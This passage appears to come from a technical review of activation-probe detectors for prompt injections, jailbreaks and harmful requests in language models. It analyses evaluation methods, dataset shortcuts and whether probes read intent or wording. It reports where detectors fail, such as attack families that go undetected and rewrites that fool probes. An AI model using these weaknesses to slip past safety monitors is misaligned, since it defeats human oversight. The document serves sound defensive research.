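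The detector's F1 fell from about 0.85 to 0.51, but this is weak evidence that new attacks are harder to detect. F1 equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of attacks missed, so it depends on how many attacks and benign prompts are in the test. A detector that catches 85% of attacks and flags 20% of benign prompts would have an F1 of about 0.83 on 1,012 of each. On one family of 200 attacks and the same 1,012 benign prompts, its F1 would be about 0.59, even with the same catch and false alarm rates. If each fold used all the benign prompts, much of the drop could have come from the smaller share of attacks in the test.

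Resetting only the threshold is reasonable for a detector that never learned from attacks, but it would be misleading for a trained probe. A probe trained on all five families has already learned what BEAST looks like, and removing BEAST from the data used to set the threshold can't undo that. Studies can mean different things by "leave-one-attack-out", so the gaps they report may not be comparable.

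### Combining the folds

The mean gives every fold the same weight, so the 100 BEAST attacks count as much as the 312 from AdvPrompter. That makes sense if each family stands for one possible future attack. Weighting by size instead measures performance on the average prompt in the collection. The choice made little difference for Fomin's Llama probe, whose accuracy was 80.6% as a plain mean over datasets and 81.8% when weighted by size.

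Neither average reveals a complete failure on one attack family, which an attacker could exploit by using that family every time. The score on the worst fold would reveal it. For Fomin's probe, that fold was HarmBench, at 42.8%. But a fold may score lowest partly by chance, especially if it is small. One of King and colleagues' folds has only 35 successful attack sessions. If a detector's true detection rate on such attacks were 80%, the standard error of the measured rate would be nearly 7 percentage points.

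Uncertainty about the mean depends more on the number of families than on the number of prompts. King and colleagues resample attacks and hosts within each fold and then average the standard errors, which captures uncertainty about their seven families but not about a new one. Qian and colleagues resample the left-out sources instead. One of their detectors raised an alarm for 45.8% of the streams that switched to a new source, with an interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. An interval this wide is appropriate because eleven attack methods provide little evidence about another method.

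The third option is to pool the scores from all folds and compute a single AUROC. The result can differ sharply from the mean, as in this invented example:

| Fold | Benign scores | Attack scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A and B pooled | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 |

Within each fold, every attack outscores every benign prompt. In the pool, each attack from fold B outscores all four benign prompts, but each attack from fold A outscores only two. That makes 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 correct pairs out of 16, or 0.75. The lower figure reflects a real difficulty, because no single threshold works for both folds. A threshold of 0.25 catches every attack but flags half of the benign prompts, and a threshold of 0.75 flags no benign prompts but misses half of the attacks. But some of the difficulty may be artificial.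 The scores in the two folds come from separately trained detectors and may sit at different levels, whereas a company would run only one detector.

Pooling can also inflate a detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to every prompt in a dataset with nine attacks and one benign prompt, and 0.1 to every prompt in a dataset with one attack and nine benign prompts. It doesn't separate attacks from benign prompts within either dataset, so each fold has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. The pooled AUROC is 0.90 only because the detector gives higher scores to the dataset with more attacks.

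Fomin has to pool results across datasets because AUROC compares attacks with benign prompts, and 11 of his 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. For an all-malicious dataset such as HarmBench, he can report the share of prompts flagged at a given threshold but not an AUROC. Averaging over the six mixed datasets avoids pooling but leaves out the other 11. For one variant of his probe, the average AUROC was 0.867, while the pooled AUROC for a nearly identical variant was 0.838.

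A researcher could also avoid the problem by leaving out one all-malicious dataset and one all-benign dataset together, and computing the AUROC between them with the same probe. Fomin's six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets would give 30 such pairs. The scores within each pair would be comparable, but the AUROC would depend heavily on the choice of benign dataset, as Nikolenko and colleagues' results did, so the researcher would need to report every pair.

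## Detectors that recognise the dataset instead of the attack

A probe can score well on a pool like Fomin's by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. He measured how much worse probes do on datasets they weren't trained on, then looked for the features responsible. The drop in performance is large, but the evidence that dataset recognition causes it is much weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

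### Accuracy on familiar and left-out datasets

Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen-3.5-2B. Across the models, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 with random folds, but only between 0.829 and 0.920 with whole datasets left out.

On Llama, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the share of attack–benign pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This drop was not visible on the official test sets, where its AUROC was 0.997. The table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on those test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

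| Dataset | Malicious | Official test prompts | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

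Deepset's gap could easily be due to chance, since an accuracy near 80% on 116 prompts has a standard error of almost 4 points. The larger gaps are far too big for chance to explain.

Results also vary between models. In InjecAgent's simulated conversations, an AI agent calls a tool, for example to check an order, and the tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 98.9% of these attacks without having trained on any of them, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none.

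A larger model doesn't solve the problem. Fomin repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B at two layers, though without the matching cross-validation, which would have taken too much computing time. The table gives the accuracy on some of the left-out datasets.

| Left-out dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, final layer | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | Llama-3.3-70B, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 98.9% | 28.7% | 64.8% |
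| BIPIA | 63.1% | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 55.8% | 50.2% | 77.5% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| Dolly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8% | 83.0% | 82.5% |

The weighted averages are within about a point of each other, but results on InjecAgent differ by up to 70 points. A good result on one left-out dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how the same method will do on another model.

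The InjecAgent figures are also hard to interpret, because the dataset contains no benign prompts. The Qwen probe may have scored every attack just below the 0.5 threshold, in which case a lower threshold would have caught them. The Llama probe may flag any conversation that involves a tool. None of Fomin's all-benign datasets consists of tool conversations, so his results can't rule this out.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. When they left APIGen-MT, a dataset of 2,500 harmless tool-use conversations, out of training, all five probes flagged more than 97% of it as attacks. Two of the datasets still in training, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, also contain agents using tools, and almost all of their prompts are attacks. The probes may have learned to treat the tool-use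 format as a sign of an attack, although the training data also included 5,000 benign tool-use prompts from another source.

The other datasets in the pool also affect the score. David and colleagues' simplest probe used the same model and layer as Fomin's. Its accuracy was 40.4% on BIPIA, compared with 63.1% for his, and 76.7% on Jayavibhav, compared with 69.1%. They also trained the probe with somewhat different settings, so the change of pool may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a score on a left-out dataset depends on both the detector and its training data, so it doesn't measure how difficult the dataset is in general.

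### A two-feature example

A simple example shows how a probe can come to depend on a prompt's source. Suppose each prompt has only two features, the strength of its harmful intent and the strength of a style peculiar to the attack dataset, such as a fixed template. Every training attack has the values (1, 2), every benign training prompt has the values (0, 0), and there are equal numbers of each.

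Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the constant *b* that minimise

Σ log(1 + e<sup>−*yz*</sup>) + λ(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>²),

where *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is the score, *y* is 1 for attacks and −1 for benign prompts, and λ sets how heavily large weights count against the solution. The features of the benign prompts are all zero, so only the attacks determine the direction of the weights. Each attack pulls them towards (1, 2), and the trained weights have that ratio whatever the value of λ.

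If the weights are exactly (1, 2) and we leave out the constant for now, training attacks score 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and benign prompts score 0. Because the groups are equally large, the boundary lies halfway between these scores, at 2.5.

| Prompt | Intent | Style | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 1 | 2 | 5 | flagged |
| Benign training prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | passed |
| New attack without the style | 1 | 0 | 1 | missed |
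| New benign prompt with the style | 0 | 2 | 4 | flagged |

The probe makes no mistakes on prompts like those in its training data but gets both new prompts wrong. Intent alone would also have separated the training prompts, but with a larger penalty. For a 5-point gap between the groups, the penalty is 1² + 2² = 5 times λ with weights of (1, 2) on intent and style, 6.25 times λ with style alone (0, 2.5), and 25 times λ with intent alone (5, 0).

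These mistakes depend on style being stronger than intent. If the training attacks were at (1, 1), the two weights would be equal and both new prompts would lie exactly on the boundary. Adding benign prompts with the style, at (0, 2), to the training set would also help. Style would no longer distinguish attacks from all the benign prompts, so with a weak penalty its weight would fall almost to zero.

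Enron may be a real example of what the last row describes. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron test e-mails when it was trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% of Enron e-mails when he left that dataset out of training. Without Enron, most of the e-mails in the training data probably came from LLMail and BIPIA, where e-mails usually carry attacks. He didn't directly test whether this explains the increase.

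### Reading the source from the activations

A probe can use the source of a prompt only if the activations reveal it. To test whether they do, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. In five-fold cross-validation, the classifier was right for 89.1% of prompts when it used the same final-layer activations as the main probe, and for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of mostly zero values.

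Fomin compares the classifier's 96.6% accuracy with the 5.6% expected from guessing at random among 18 datasets. Always answering BIPIA, the largest dataset, would be right about 14% of the time, which is still far below the classifier's accuracy.

This result shows that the attack-detection probe could have used differences between the datasets as a shortcut, but not that it did. Collections of company e-mails, coding instructions and password games differ in topic and format, so a classifier should be able to tell them apart even if the probe doesn't use those differences.

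### Counting shortcut features

Fomin looked for shortcuts in the probe's weights. A single entry of a raw activation often responds to several unrelated things, so he used the sparse autoencoder's features instead. These are easier to interpret from the texts that activate them most. For Llama, the autoencoder turns the 4,096 entries of a layer-27 activation into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at each token.

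He trained a probe on these features using all the datasets, and then again with each dataset left out. If *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature *j* in the full probe and *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r*<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> (*w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / *w*<sub>j</sub>).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe, 3.8 when Enron is left out and 1.0 when Mosscap is left out, and its weight stays above 3 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 1.0/4.0, or 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so this one qualifies. A negative retention means the weight changed sign when a dataset was left out.

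By this definition, 14 of the 50 most important features on Llama were shortcuts, or 28%. On Gemma-3-27B, it was 22 of 50, or 44%. The share depends heavily on where the cut-offs lie, as these results for Llama show:

| Features counted | Retention cut-off | Share counted as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Top 50 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Top 50 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Top 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Top 200 | 0.5 | 43% |

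Fomin also divides the 14 shortcuts by how much more often they are active on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Eight are active less than 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. He calls these pure shortcuts because they seem to identify a dataset, for example by its e-mail signatures. The other six do separate malicious from benign prompts, but only when a particular dataset is in the training data. The size of each group depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 1.0 gives 3 pure shortcuts and 11 others, and a cut-off of 2.0 gives 13 and 1.

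Low retention doesn't show whether a feature reflects a dataset's formatting or a real attack that appears mainly in that dataset. For example, Mosscap is the only dataset in the pool devoted to password extraction, apart from the tiny Gandalf. A feature that responds to requests for a secret password is a legitimate sign of that attack, but it would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, so the retention formula would count it as a shortcut. Of the 14 shortcuts, Fomin traces six to Mosscap and three to LLMail, both of which contain only attacks.

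Retention is the minimum over 18 retrained probes, so it is also low for any feature whose weight drops in just one of them, for any reason. Most weights were fairly stable. Of the top 200 features, 179 kept the same sign in every fold, and the rank correlation between the full probe's weights and a retrained probe's weights averaged 0.89.

### Removing the shortcuts

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on left-out datasets with both attacks and benign prompts went from 0.867 to 0.866. The score rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. If shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should have improved the average.

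Fomin concludes that his shortcut analysis identifies which features depend on particular datasets, and he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap. He attributes the unchanged score to other features that carry the same information and take over. That is plausible with 131,072 features, many of them correlated, so the test can't rule out shortcuts as a cause. It does show that the 14 features on the list aren't individually important.

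The analysis also uses the sparse-autoencoder probe on Llama rather than the raw-activation probe that produced the headline result. The sparse-autoencoder probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.838 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the raw-activation probe. Fomin didn't compute retention for the raw activations.

He did run a test on them that doesn't depend on a list of features:

1. Train a linear classifier to name the dataset of each prompt, out of 17.
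2. Find the 16 directions in activation space that matter most to this classifier. Its weights for 17 datasets differ from each other along at most 16 directions.
3. Remove the part of every activation that lies along those directions.
4. Train and test the attack probe on what remains.
5. For comparison, do the same with ten sets of 16 random directions.

Removing the random directions changed the score on left-out datasets by −0.02 points on average, with a spread of 0.13. Removing the dataset directions lowered it by 1.75 points, so the attack probe does use information that identifies datasets. The probe's weights are further evidence, because 9.2% of their norm lay in the 16 dataset directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance (16 of 4,096 dimensions).

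But the score went down. If the directions contained only misleading information about the source, the probe should have done better without them. The effect differed greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. The score probably fell because most attack datasets contain one kind of attack, so a direction that identifies Mosscap also identifies password extraction, and removing it removes information about the attack too. The test may also have left some dataset information in place, because a newly trained classifier can sometimes find other directions that reveal the source.

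### Mixed datasets and pooled scores

When a dataset contains both attacks and benign prompts, recognising the dataset can explain only part of a high score. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are attacks, so a probe that recognised only the dataset could score no better than about 50% on it. The limit is 60% for Qualifire and 70% for SafeGuard. With those datasets in training, Fomin's probe scored 94.5% on Jayavibhav, 95.8% on Qualifire and 97.9% on SafeGuard, so it must have learned to separate attacks from benign prompts within each one.

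That ability fell sharply on Jayavibhav and Qualifire when the dataset being tested was missing from training. The probe had apparently learned rules that work inside a particular dataset. These rules could rely on templates shared by the dataset's attacks, or on its makers' idea of what counts as malicious. So the problem is broader than recognising a prompt's source, and adding benign prompts to every attack dataset wouldn't necessarily solve it.

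Fomin reports an accuracy gap of 12.5 points (range 3.4 to 22.2) across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA. He gives 41.1 points when BIPIA is included, but this can't be right for the Llama probe in his main results. The probe's accuracy on the six left-out datasets, weighted by size, is about 74%, so the gap couldn't be more than 26 points even if cross-validated accuracy were perfect.

The choice of threshold can account for part of an accuracy gap, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold, but Fomin's headline AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which can also distort the result.

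David and colleagues calculated the AUROC both ways on the seven mixed datasets in their pool. Their probes read either the end of the user's message or all of its tokens:

| Probe | Pooled AUROC | Mean within datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.018 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.018 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.097 |
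| Attention, learned weighting of all tokens | 0.810 | 0.918 | 0.108 |
| MultiMax, highest values over all tokens | 0.839 | 0.879 | 0.040 |

The cross-validated AUROC was 0.998. Pooling accounts for about 2 of the 20 points lost by the linear last-token probe, the kind Fomin used, and for more than half of the attention probe's loss. If pooling also accounts for about 2 of the 8.4 points lost by Fomin's Llama probe, it would not explain the other 6 or so. This estimate is rough because his figure also includes the 11 datasets with a single label.

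Some of the remaining drop may come from the comparison itself. The 0.998 covers all 29 datasets, including those whose source reveals the label, while the means cover only mixed datasets. The means are also uncertain, since the linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation* (2018) reports the same trade-off in ordinary cross-validation, where averaging removes the bias from pooling but gives variable results on small datasets.

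One cause of the pooling bias is a change in the balance of labels. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that leaving out one example with a high label lowers the average label of the remaining training data, and that models tend to predict values close to that average. Leaving out whole datasets can have the same effect. Without Mosscap, the malicious share of Fomin's training data falls from 47% to 41%, which would tend to lower the scores of the attacks being tested. But his default training gives the two labels equal total weight, so the change in balance probably contributes little to his gap.

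Results on single datasets, where one probe produces all the scores, are the clearest evidence that pooling is only part of the explanation. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.655 on left-out BIPIA, closer to chance than to a perfect ranking, and 0.994 on SafeGuard.

### Leaving out whole attack categories

Accuracy varied widely between left-out datasets of the same kind of attack, which suggests that the probes didn't mainly learn the kind of attack. Accuracy was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although both contain plain harmful requests. It was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, which both contain hidden instructions. Fomin attributes the spread to formatting, style and structure. Differences in difficulty and labelling could also contribute, since some HarmBench requests come with additional context and some of BIPIA's planted instructions are harmless in themselves.

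The large drop on plain harmful requests when Fomin left out both datasets together was an exception. Across all categories, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered the pooled AUROC by 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6. The change was consistent across datasets, with *p* below 0.001 in a sign test on 16 of them, but its size depended on the category:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
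|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench are unusually close to each other in activation space, which may explain the size of the drop on plain harmful requests.

The last row is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, in which the probe merely recognises datasets such as Dolly or Enron. When all five benign datasets were left out of training, the only benign training prompts came from the mixed datasets, yet the probe still classified 90.5% of the left-out benign prompts as benign. So it had learned something about ordinary prompts that carried over to new collections, though the false-positive rate rose from 5.8% to 9.5%.

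### Seven attempted remedies

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probe less dependent on particular datasets. The table shows how each changed the overall result on left-out datasets. The first six were tested on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training, which penalises internal features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
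| Weighting each prompt by 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1/√*n* | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the labels, within each dataset or over the whole pool | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to eliminating the gap. The average for domain-adversarial training combines a 13-point gain on BIPIA with a 9-point loss on Mosscap. Balancing the labels could help only a little, because the original probe already weighted them equally overall.

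The two-feature example shows why reweighting prompts may do so little. If each attack counted twice, training would still move the probe's weights towards (1, 2), because every attack in training would still have the style and no benign prompt would. Reweighting can't add the missing combinations, such as harmless prompts in the format of an attack dataset. More datasets may include some of them, but David and colleagues still found a large gap with 29 datasets.

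David and colleagues had more success by changing where the probe reads. Their method adds about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, takes the activation at the end of that text, and discards the text before the model answers. The probe always reads the same token after the same words, so its input depends less on how the user's message ends. After retraining, the linear probe's accuracy on left-out datasets rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. They tested only one such text in this way. Their MultiMax probe, which reads the whole message, reached 82.1% without the added text, still far below the accuracy of more than 99% in cross-validation.

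## Whether probes read harmful intent or wording

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have learned the phrasing and vocabulary of its training attacks, which vary between datasets, rather than how to recognise particular datasets. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, not the Wang and colleagues who studied household robots) argues that probes for malicious prompts learn wording in this way. Later experiments also found that wording strongly affects the scores, but several found that probes respond to harmful intent too, in a way that simple word counts don't reproduce.

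### Unseen datasets and harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, as probes on the last-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. They trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested probes on datasets not used in training. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the accuracy for some of the seven models.

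| Model | Malicious training set | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
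| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Reading a different layer didn't prevent the drop in score. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 97.9% on familiar datasets but 23.3% on AdvBench. A probe on the middle layer scored 99.6% and 31.7%.

To test how well prompts can be classified by wording alone, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers. These count how often each word, or each sequence of two or three words, appears in malicious and benign training prompts, and combine the counts as if the words were independent. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. A classifier can therefore do well on the in-distribution test with little more than word counts, although a probe could reach the same score by other means.

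A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of attacks with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responded only to harm would flag none of these rewrites, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with Alpaca flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts and 79.0% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts. Across three models, two benign training sets and four attack collections, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine.

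GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing their sentence structure but not their meaning. The Llama probe now classified 96.0% of the AdvBench versions and 98.0% of the HarmBench versions as harmless. The Gemma-3-4B probe improved to 82.7% and 90.5%, and the Qwen2.5-14B probe to 99.8% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of the attack prompts.

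The safe prompts in XSTest use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, so they test whether the probes react to vocabulary rather than harmful intent. The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Training on a single pair of datasets makes shortcuts especially likely. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. A probe trained on the two could treat question form as a sign of harm and so classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as benign. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why some probes miss almost every harmful prompt in a new dataset.

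Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found an even simpler shortcut. In that study's copies of the datasets, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. If Wang and colleagues' copies differed in the same way, a probe reading the last token could have used the full stop, and rewrites that preserved the prompt's structure would have kept that full stop.

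Accuracy at one threshold also doesn't show how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly, which is consistent with an AUROC anywhere from close to 0 to about 0.95. The AUROC would be about 0.95 if the HarmBench prompts it missed all scored just below the threshold and above every unflagged Dolly prompt. For the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, the possible range is 0.25 to 0.90.

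Llorente-Saguer's probes still generally ranked harmful prompts from new datasets above harmless ones, although their training data was just as narrow, consisting of 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts with final punctuation removed. Across 12 small models, the mean AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.979 for HarmBench against the safe XSTest prompts. The results for JailbreakBench's harmful requests were almost the same. These probes used the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, and their harmful training prompts were instructions, as were most of the harmful test prompts, so the difference from Wang and colleagues' results has several possible causes.

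A probe that flags the harmless rewrites may still respond to intent. The two-feature probe from the previous section gives intent a positive weight, yet it flags a harmless prompt in the attack dataset's style and passes one without that style, much as Wang and colleagues' probes did with the rewrites and their paraphrases. We can see its response to intent only by comparing scores, since an attack in that style scores 5 and a harmless prompt in the same style scores 4. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy rather than scores, and paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. Their experiments are strong evidence that phrasing can decide whether a probe flags a prompt, but they don't rule out a contribution from intent.

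### Harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself. Besides its 250 safe prompts, XSTest has 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a person matches the one about killing a Python process. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each combining one or two types of safe prompt with their unsafe counterparts, and left out one group at a time.

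On four models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Trigger words can't explain the difference because they appear in both harmful and harmless prompts.

The probes' advantage was smaller on a second test, which combined toxic prompts from OR-Bench with harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The lowest score, for Llama-3.1-8B, was too close to the text classifier's to conclude with confidence that the probe did better. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these false alarms may reflect disagreements about what counts as harmful.

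In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) also matched the topic of each pair. Language models drafted pairs of similarly worded requests, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work on the same subject, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. For example, one request might involve deploying malware and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation.

The main probe's weight vector was the difference between the average harmful and average benign activations. Like Llorente-Saguer's probe, it was trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The table compares it, across five models, with two text classifiers trained on the same prompts. The broad test uses other AdvBench prompts and the safe half of XSTest.

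| Detector | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 matched pairs | Harmful request scored higher than its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 83–93% of pairs |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 59% of pairs |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 70% of pairs |

The last column is the comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' study. In most pairs, the probe scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one. But scores varied from pair to pair, so one pair's harmless request often scored higher than another pair's harmful one. Thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of the training-source attacks caught 94–100% of the harmful requests here and blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones.

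The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80%, so sensitivity to alarming words varies between probes. But a low false-alarm rate on XSTest doesn't show that a probe responds to the prompts' meaning, since Schwarz's two text classifiers also flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of them. The low rates may only mean that XSTest's short questions don't resemble AdvBench's attacks.

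### Whether the activations contain intent

When a probe fails to distinguish harm from wording, the activations may lack the necessary information, or the probe may not have learned to use it. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, and the answers were correct for 96.5–100% of prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding.

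The percentages make that inference look stronger than it is. The four datasets are easy to tell apart by wording, and the test didn't include the harmless rewrites or XSTest. A model might also judge whether a prompt is harmful only when asked to, in which case the activation at the end of an ordinary prompt need not contain that judgment.

Schwarz trained new probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others. On three models, the AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also worked on two separate collections of 120 and 217 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.930–0.982. So the activations contained information that separated these requests, but the original probe hadn't learned to rely on it from its training data.

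Even this doesn't establish that the information was about intent. A classifier trained on word counts from the matched pairs reached 0.955, so the drafting models had evidently left verbal clues to which request was harmful, and a probe can learn these as it learned the old ones. Schwarz also found no measurable gain from activation scores over text-only scores on these pairs.

Another of Schwarz's probes did well without training on matched pairs. It learned from 3,008 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and gave less weight to directions in which activations vary for other reasons. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945–0.974, and it ranked every pair correctly on all three models. This suggests that broader training data helps, but it may account for only part of the improvement because Schwarz also changed the prompt formatting and how the probe combined tokens.

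Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, and the harmful prompts overlapped with their harmless rewrites. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. But Llorente-Saguer found that the direction separating harmful from benign prompts lay about 82° from the main direction of variation among benign prompts. Two groups that differ along such a direction can overlap in a plot like Wang and colleagues', even if a linear probe separates them easily.

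Llorente-Saguer also tested models altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Probe AUROC stayed within 0.003 of its value on the unaltered models, so these probes weren't merely predicting a refusal. Two probes at the same layer both separated harmful from benign prompts well, though their directions were about 73° apart. One took the highest values over the user's message, and the other used the end of the formatted prompt. There was therefore no unique "harm direction", and the direction a probe finds may not be what the model uses.

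David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether asking the model to classify a prompt makes its activations easier to read. They added a short instruction after the user's message and took the activation at the end of that instruction. They tested the probes on datasets left out of training, from a pool of 13. The table shows the change in mean AUROC relative to no added text.

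| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 points | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |

Instructing Llama to classify prompts as malicious or benign raised the AUROC on left-out HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Using the meaningless labels A and B instead worked about as well on average. Qwen's scores were already near the maximum.

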